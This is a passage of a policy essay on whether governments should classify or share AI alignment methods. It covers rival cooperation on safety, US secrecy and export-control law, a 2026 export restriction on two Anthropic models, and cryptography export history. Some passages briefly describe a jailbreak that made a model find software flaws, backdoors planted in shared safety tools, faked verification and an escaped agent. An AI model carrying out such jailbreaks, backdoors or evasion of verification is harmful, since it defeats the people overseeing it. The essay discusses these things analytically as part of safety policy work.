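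Neither model settles whether to share an alignment method. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can gain safety only by giving up speed, exactly one team wins, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. A good alignment method would reduce the speed a team must give up to be safe, and sharing it would do so for both sides, but the model includes neither possibility. It is more useful as a warning about sharing methods that also increase capability. If sharing one shrinks the leader's lead, the leader may respond by taking more risks.

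### Which safety work rivals could do together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which work a country could share without losing much. Rivals have found such work before. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to verify limits on nuclear explosions, and the early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked. American and Chinese scientists already write AI safety papers together, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-author such papers with Americans.

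The paper identifies four risks of cooperating on AI safety:

- The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, including in countries that take no part.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It may expose secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers have to study in order to model an AI attack on it.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

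Bucknall and colleagues then compare evaluation with three other areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including company safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research.

| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
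|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms what a developer already knows | Unlikely on the same condition | Possible, especially through inspections of data centres and chips | A rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides already know the subject | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct access to systems, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
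| Infrastructure | Possible, since the same tools serve capability research | Less likely, since both sides can use it and watch each other | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse of computers or tampering |
| Evaluation | Mostly indirect, when developers chase a benchmark | Possible if testers share elicitation techniques | Likely for hacking and weapons, but not for bias or false claims | Small for a shared dataset, larger for joint tests on real models |

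Verification methods and protocols are the safest to share with a rival. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution. Developing the verification tools openly and paying people who find flaws in them would make it harder to hide a backdoor. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little.

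The paper is more cautious about evaluation because a rival could use the testers' elicitation techniques to improve its own models. One example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' results on many tasks. Countries could still cooperate on tests for false claims, or on making evaluations more reliable in general.

These ratings are the researchers' judgments and cover only the risks. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area for later work, so a protocol rated very safe to share might achieve little. None of the four areas includes ways to train models or read their internal workings, which are the methods a government would be most tempted to classify.

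War would also weaken some of these conclusions. An inspector who visits a data centre learns where it is and how it is guarded, which is useful for planning an air strike. War would affect the sharing of protocols less, because an enemy can read a published rule for shutting down a runaway agent without visiting any site.

### The case for locking down and the case for publishing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought American laboratories protected their work so badly that China could steal their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", meaning the techniques behind new models. He estimated that these techniques could give as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He wanted strict vetting of staff, isolated data centres and secure rooms for sensitive work,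 and he thought companies would need the government's help to do this. He also expected some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Part of his argument is that a country with a comfortable lead can stop to solve alignment problems before it builds something more powerful, while a country with a rival close behind cannot. The race model supports this point, since in it the leader's safety level rises with its lead.

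Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned with techniques for building capability, so his argument applies to an alignment method only if the method also builds capability. The two kinds of method are hard to separate. For example, he expected reinforcement learning to be part of the next advance in capability, and alignment researchers had done much to establish it for language models. Such methods also may not stay secret for long. OpenAI kept the training method for its o1 reasoning models secret in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own method for R1 four months later.

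*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that governments should keep capability research private but publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and evaluations. In its example, the United States discovers a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If it classifies the method, its rivals keep using less safe systems, and the risk that somebody loses control of an AI system stays the same. If it publishes the method, it loses a little of its lead in capability but makes everyone much safer.

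The post assumes that C in the calculation is close to zero. It claims that alignment methods "don't help you win wars or build better products", which is wrong about RLHF, a method the post elsewhere admits improves both alignment and capability. It proposes publishing such methods without the details relevant to capability, and accepting a small loss where that is impossible. But the details that made InstructGPT safer were largely the ones that made it useful, so removing them would have left little to publish.

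The post's argument is stronger for methods that add little capability. It lists interpretability tools, benchmarks, monitoring and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Even this list is too broad, because developers can train models on a cyber range, and a published list of weaknesses helps attackers until someone fixes them. The proposal also omits risk compensation, which could reduce its ten minutes substantially.

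The post says security agencies are unlikely to publish alignment methods voluntarily. It proposes that legislatures require publication, that an independent body like NIST decide what counts as alignment, and that international inspectors check compliance, as they do for nuclear material. A country at war would probably suspend all three measures. The proposal therefore has a better chance before a war, and methods already published could not be made secret again once fighting started.

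### How the United States and China have behaved

The United States and China are rivals at peace, so their conduct probably shows the most that two countries at war would share.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments would draw up best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

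After a second summit, in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

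A country has reason to use the incident channel, because telling a rival that an agent has escaped may save both countries from an accident and need not reveal how the agent was built. But experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two governments to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

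On 10 November, Bessent went further, saying he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning, the risk depends on what those practices contain. A checklist of what to test would reveal little compared with instructions for getting the best performance out of a hacking model.

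Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, which China opposed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports this and also reports that Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China had taken a similar position before. In October 2023, Xi's government launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called on countries to exchange information and cooperate technically on governing AI. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development.

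China may be sincere about safety, but it also gains from this position. It stands to learn more from an exchange than the United States does as long as its models are behind, and CAISI estimates that they trail by eight months. In the official statements from both summits, China commits to talks and a channel but does not offer to share any specific safety research.

Trump was more openly competitive. During the Shenzhen trip, he said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Brazilian report adds that the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Back in Washington, Trump said the two countries could work on safeguards together but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes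 Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, who thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting was about war. Bessent said that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other was keeping the new promise. Research on verification would help with that, and Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the safest areas to share.

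By 21 November there was no public sign that the governments had exchanged testing practices. They had agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions, while the United States tightened its controls on chips. This roughly fits the calculation that rivals will cooperate when it means giving up little capability and otherwise compete.

None of the official statements about the dialogue mentions sharing or classifying an alignment method. That reveals little about what either government does in secret, because neither would have a reason to announce that it had classified a method.

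## Legal powers to make private AI research secret

Suppose an American AI company discovers a better way to detect hidden objectives in a model, using only its own money, staff and computers. No American law lets officials make that result secret just because a rival would want it. They would have to use one of several narrower powers, most of which depend on the company's dealings with the government, the Patent Office or foreigners. Export control is the most flexible of these, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of it led Anthropic to take two models offline.

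### Classification and government contracts

Executive Order 13526, issued by the Obama administration and still in force, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it.

The information must also belong to one of eight categories. An alignment method could qualify as a scientific or technological matter relating to national security, and a report on a model's weaknesses could fall under vulnerabilities of systems. The main obstacle to classifying a private laboratory's result is therefore ownership. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, so an agency does not gain control of a company's discovery just by taking an interest in it.

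A government contract or grant can remove that obstacle. If a company develops a monitoring method for the National Security Agency under contract, it has produced the method for the government. Contractors and grant-holders who believe their work needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A contract can also require the company to submit papers for review or keep results confidential, even when the work is unclassified. These terms bind only those who accept them. A company can refuse to sign, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that it can suffer for refusing.

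The order bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security", or from classifying anything to restrain competition. The ban on classifying basic research gives alignment researchers limited protection, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national-security agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable and steerable. An official could therefore argue that work on either goal is clearly related to national security.

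People with authorised access can challenge a classification inside the agency and then appeal to a panel of senior officials. Outsiders can only ask for a review of whether the information should stay secret, which is hard to do for a method they have never heard of. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. A leak does not automatically end the classification, so cleared researchers might still be unable to discuss a method that foreign laboratories were already using.

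### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, applies to information whether or not the government owns it. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, without any official deciding to classify it. The law applies to everyone, including people who have never held a clearance or taken government money. The government can prosecute people who disclose the data intending to harm the United States or having reason to believe the disclosure will harm it, and can ask a court to stop publication.

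The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI because it defines Restricted Data by subject. A technique for making a language model honest is not data about nuclear weapons or nuclear material, however dangerous the model might be. One small area of safety work may overlap with the Act. If a company tests whether its model can help design a nuclear bomb and the model produces a good answer, that answer could arguably be Restricted Data, but the method for training the model to refuse the question would not be. Congress would have to pass a new law to create a similar rule for AI.

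Such a law would raise a constitutional question that the courts left open in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked out the design from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the article because he thought the possible harm of nuclear proliferation outweighed the harm of delaying publication.

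The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper published a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article that November. No higher court decided whether Congress can require secrecy for an idea that a private person works out from public sources, or whether a judge may stop that person from publishing it. The one ruling for the government came from a trial judge at a preliminary stage, and other courts need not follow it. That ruling also concerned the hydrogen bomb, and the government would have a harder time persuading a judge that a paper on lie detection in chatbots posed a comparable danger.

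### Patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions only when somebody applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An inventor who discloses it anyway can lose the patent and be imprisoned for up to two years.

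A secrecy order on a patent application lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and orders last longer in wartime or a national emergency. The Patent Office had a little over 6,000 orders in force in September 2022, most of them from earlier years. An applicant can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation for losses the order causes.

An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. Many alignment methods are hard to patent anyway, because American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas or mathematics. Alignment researchers usually publish their work or keep it as a trade secret instead.

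### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct the supply of goods and services needed for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies. In 2023 the Biden administration used that power to require developers of very large models to report their safety-test results. Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025.

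None of this forbids a company from publishing its own research. The Act's confidentiality rule mainly restrains officials, who may not reveal business secrets that companies give them. The government could classify its own analysis of a company's report, but the company would keep its copy of the original findings. A company could also ask a court to rule that an order went beyond the Act.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the government can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that this law would have been an even weaker basis than export-control law for the action against Anthropic's models. One reason is the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using these powers to control "informational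 materials". A research paper clearly fits that description, though lawyers can argue over whether a running AI model does.

### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, usually by publishing rules and lists of controlled items. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a licence requirement on that company at once. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

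Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, he ordered the company to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

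A foreign person includes anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever that person lives. The letter therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". This rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

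Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick asserted that risk but did not explain the facts behind it. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some basis, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

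The company and the administration gave very different accounts of what had gone wrong. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models.

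David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a far more serious problem. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he claimed that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials acted only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

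The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how much the jailbreak revealed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, and its own tests showed that weaker models could reproduce the results. But outsiders cannot check the evaluation Kessler described, and some uses of a jailbreak may be much more dangerous than the one demonstrated.

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the controls to let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June, he lifted the remaining requirements for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new safety filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards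 and called them "extraordinarily strong", but its finding provides little evidence about the version that had alarmed officials.

Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, and that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic also agreed to dedicate computing power to joint research with the government. Depending on the terms, officials might be able to classify the results as information produced for the government, which they could not do with research Anthropic did alone.

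### Challenging an export-control letter

Lawyers doubt that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting a model. The user never sees the weights or source code, and BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

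Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences.

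Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. Such lawsuits are difficult because the 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally must show that officials violated the Constitution or acted outside the statute altogether.

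### From models to technical knowledge

The June letter covered two models and did not mention alignment methods, and Anthropic's researchers could still publish papers on how they had built Fable 5's safeguards. But the same power may fit technical knowledge better than it fits access to a model. The 2018 law defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. A researcher who explains an unpublished training method to a foreign colleague has therefore transferred technology, while someone who prompts Fable 5 learns almost nothing about how it works.

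The Commerce Department could therefore write to a company, naming the methods behind a particular model, asserting a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and requiring a licence before any foreign person learns those methods. The requirement would cover emails, shared code and office conversations. If 30 of the company's 100 alignment researchers were foreign nationals, it would have to obtain licences for them or move them to other work. Rozenshtein warns that controls on model weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Controls on safety methods would exclude such people even more directly.

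Officials would have to show that the method was necessary for a specific controlled item, which would be easier for a filter built into one model than for a general idea such as RLHF. They would also have to act before the research was published, because export controls exempt published research. If they tried to stop a company from publishing, they would face the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left unresolved, as well as later rulings that treat source code as speech.

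A company may comply with a restriction without challenging it in court. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not cooperate with voluntary testing. A company that fears losing its main product for 18 days might withhold a paper when an official asks, and there may be no formal record of the restriction.

The published rules have moved away from controlling model weights. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule. A new rule formally removed the weights from the list on 19 November 2026 while tightening controls on advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule left BIS able to send individual letters.

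### British and Chinese powers

In Britain, too, the government's power to make research secret depends largely on the researcher's relationship with the state. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials and government contractors, and the Patents Act 1977 lets the Patent Office block publication of a sensitive application. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to private research when someone acquires it, including ideas, information and techniques with economic value. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, a decision the university could have challenged in court. The Act gives the government no general power to stop a laboratory from publishing a paper.

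The Chinese government has much wider powers. Its state secrets law, last revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret and does not require the state to own the information. The law binds all organisations and citizens, and the secrecy authorities settle disputes over whether something is a state secret. Companies also need permission to export technologies on a government list, to which China added personalised recommendation algorithms in 2020. Even so, DeepSeek published how it trained R1, and Alibaba's researchers released the code for their attention gate.

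## How cryptography was treated as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, American law put most encryption products, including software for encrypting private email, on the same export list as tanks and missiles. Cryptography, the study of such methods, is the closest precedent for restricting alignment research. It was mainly defensive, and civilians did much of the work in the open, but intelligence services had strong reasons to control it. In the late 1970s the US government tried to stop researchers from publishing and largely failed, but its export controls kept strong encryption out of many products for another two decades.

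### The British discovery of public-key encryption

People who wanted to exchange encrypted messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces struggled to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis worked on encryption for GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that, like everyone else, he thought a shared secret was unavoidable until he found a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Under the report's proposal, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, so an eavesdropper would hear only the noise even though the callers had shared no secret.

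In 1970, Ellis proved in an internal paper that written messages could in theory work the same way. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, which relies on how hard it is to work out which two large prime numbers somebody has multiplied together. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described essentially the same method, known as RSA, in April 1977.

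Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public. They choose a base, x, and a modulus, q, which anyone may know. Each picks a secret number, a or b, and sends the other the remainder when xᵃ or xᵇ is divided by q. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret number, divides by q again, and keeps the remainder as the key.

If x = 5, q = 23, a = 6 and b = 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and both end up with 2. An eavesdropper who sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 has to work out one of the secret powers, a or b, which is easy here but takes an impractical amount of computing if q has hundreds of digits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same method in November 1976. GCHQ did not disclose its own discovery until 1997, according to the American government profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

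Secrecy therefore gave Britain a lead of about three and a half years on Cocks's method, but there is little sign that Britain used it. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see their discovery as a way to manage keys and never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. He seems to be wrong about keys, since Ellis started from the problem of managing them, but Ellis's account describes no work on signatures. The idea now protects most internet commerce, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, was also slow to see its value. A classified NSA history from 1981 lists the idea's drawbacks and does not accept it "as a wave of the future".

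### The secret in the design of DES

In 1971, a British bank asked IBM how to secure messages from its cash machines. IBM's work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and which banks also used. The NSA gave IBM's project leader a security clearance and worked with him on the design. An official NSA history of the Cold War describes the 56-bit key length as a compromise. IBM's original version had used 128 bits, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the shorter key made the cipher far easier to break by trying them all.

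IBM's designers also knew of a cleverer attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, over 16 rounds. In each round it mixes in part of the key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, which replace six bits with four. An attacker without the key cannot follow one message through the rounds, but can partly follow the difference between two messages, because the key cancels out:

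(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The attacker knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ, whatever the key is. The attacker can't be certain how the outputs will differ, but some differences are more likely than others. For example, 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, and in 8 of those pairs the outputs differ by 0010. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, only 2 would.

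The attacker links likely differences into a path through the rounds and gets the target's machine to encrypt a huge number of chosen pairs. The attacker then looks for a pair whose outputs have the predicted difference, because that pair reveals part of the key.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how he and IBM's other designers resisted the attack. They allowed no output difference to occur in more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box on the path cuts the attacker's chances to a quarter or less. Further rules forced differences to spread to more S-boxes. The best path left to an attacker goes through three S-boxes in every second round, with a probability each time of:

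7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

The attacker can skip some of the rounds at either end but still has to succeed at this step about six times in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) describes an attack on the full cipher that requires about that many chosen messages. This is fewer than the 72 quadrillion possible keys, but the attack was still impractical because only the target's own machine can encrypt the chosen messages, whereas an attacker can try keys on any computer.

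The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, it kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Outsiders rediscovered the method and began publishing it in 1990. The National Research Council credits the NSA with suggesting some of the changes that strengthened DES. Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, credits his team, but the two accounts are compatible.

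This is cryptography's best example of secrecy that worked. American banks got a strong cipher, and the NSA kept a tool for breaking weaker ones. But critics who could not see the design rules suspected that the NSA had built in a trapdoor, even after a Senate committee cleared the agency. Designers elsewhere also did not know what to guard against. In 1988 a researcher used some of the same ideas to break an early version of FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese telephone company NTT.

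IBM's team also missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis and doesn't require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith writes that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant to this attack but that, as far as he remembers, the team did not use one.

### Attempts to stop publication

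The NSA's history of the Cold War says that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". One idea was to apply the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules on weapons exports, to academic papers. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who had promoted this idea inside the agency, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) before a symposium on cryptography. He gave only his home address and warned that the speakers might need government approval.

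The IEEE went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend them if necessary. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Both statements are probably true of the letter, though the agency was considering the same idea at the time.

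Secrecy orders on patent applications gave the NSA a firmer legal basis. In spring 1978, the Patent Office sent one to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone except federal agents how it worked. The order lasted about two months. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, encloses an order that is almost certainly Davida's with the names removed, and says the university got the order lifted without a formal appeal.

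Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order covering a cheap voice scrambler. According to an internal history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), Inman requested this one himself, having decided to "err on the side of national security". The government withdrew the order in October 1978 after protests.

According to the NSA's history from 1981, the agency feared that if good American mathematicians studied codes and code-breaking in public, foreign governments would learn from them and protect their messages better. It thought researchers were less likely to discover a way to break American codes. The agency had tried comparing cryptography to nuclear weapons research, which Congress had restricted, but found that the public saw no comparable danger.

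Inman then turned to persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, a university association, set up a study group. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought voluntary review might lead to compulsory review.

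By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. It reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the agency had requested only a few changes and that the review system had apparently done no lasting harm to research. The NSA still worried that a major breakthrough might get into print before its reviewers could react.

### Export licences and weak keys

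Diffie and Landau (2000) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government soon realised it could control products even if it could not control research. They criticise the policy, and Diffie helped invent the technology, but their account of the rules is detailed.

A company that wanted to export encryption needed a licence from the State Department that named the customer. Getting one took weeks or months, and many software companies could not name their customers in advance because they sold through dealers. In 1992, the NSA agreed to faster approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key. Even weak encryption could hamper the NSA if enough people used it, because interception equipment has a fraction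 of a second to select which messages to record.

The limits also weakened security inside the United States. Typical American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad. Building a second, stronger version for American customers was expensive and would have shown foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product, so many companies sold the weak version to everyone.

The controls worked badly against people who gave software away. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year before the government dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book. It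 generally accepted that the First Amendment protected source code on paper, and claimed control only over electronic copies.

Two academics challenged that distinction in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of an encryption program he had written. In May 1999, a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because officials had too much discretion and no court could review their decisions. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing and the panel never ruled.

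Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, and it accepted that national security could sometimes justify restricting code.

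*Junger* binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The *Bernstein* opinion came from the circuit that includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, but it is not binding because it was withdrawn. An alignment researcher who wanted to publish code could cite both cases but could not be sure of winning.

### Why the government relaxed the rules

In 1996, a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and recommended looser controls. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, so officials could not easily claim that the panel was unaware of the secret reasons for the policy. Late that year, President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which licenses goods with both civilian and military uses.

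Moving the licences to the Commerce Department at first changed less than it seemed to. The staff who handled them moved too, and companies could export DES freely only if they promised to develop products that let the government recover keys. The Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, had already failed to attract many users. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in under three days. Two months later, the government eased exports of 56-bit products, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

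The decisive change came in January 2000, when US export controls largely stopped depending on key length. Diffie and Landau give several reasons. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were ready to sell it. Reports about ECHELON, an American-led interception network, made European governments less willing to follow American policy. Programmers abroad could add encryption to open-source software themselves. The US government also wanted to buy secure commercial products, which its own rules discouraged companies from making. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees in the House of Representatives, and by acting first the administration kept the power to write the rules.

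The courts probably mattered less than commerce and Congress, though the risk of losing the *Bernstein* case gave the government another reason to act. By 1999, the government also could not plausibly claim that foreigners lacked strong encryption.

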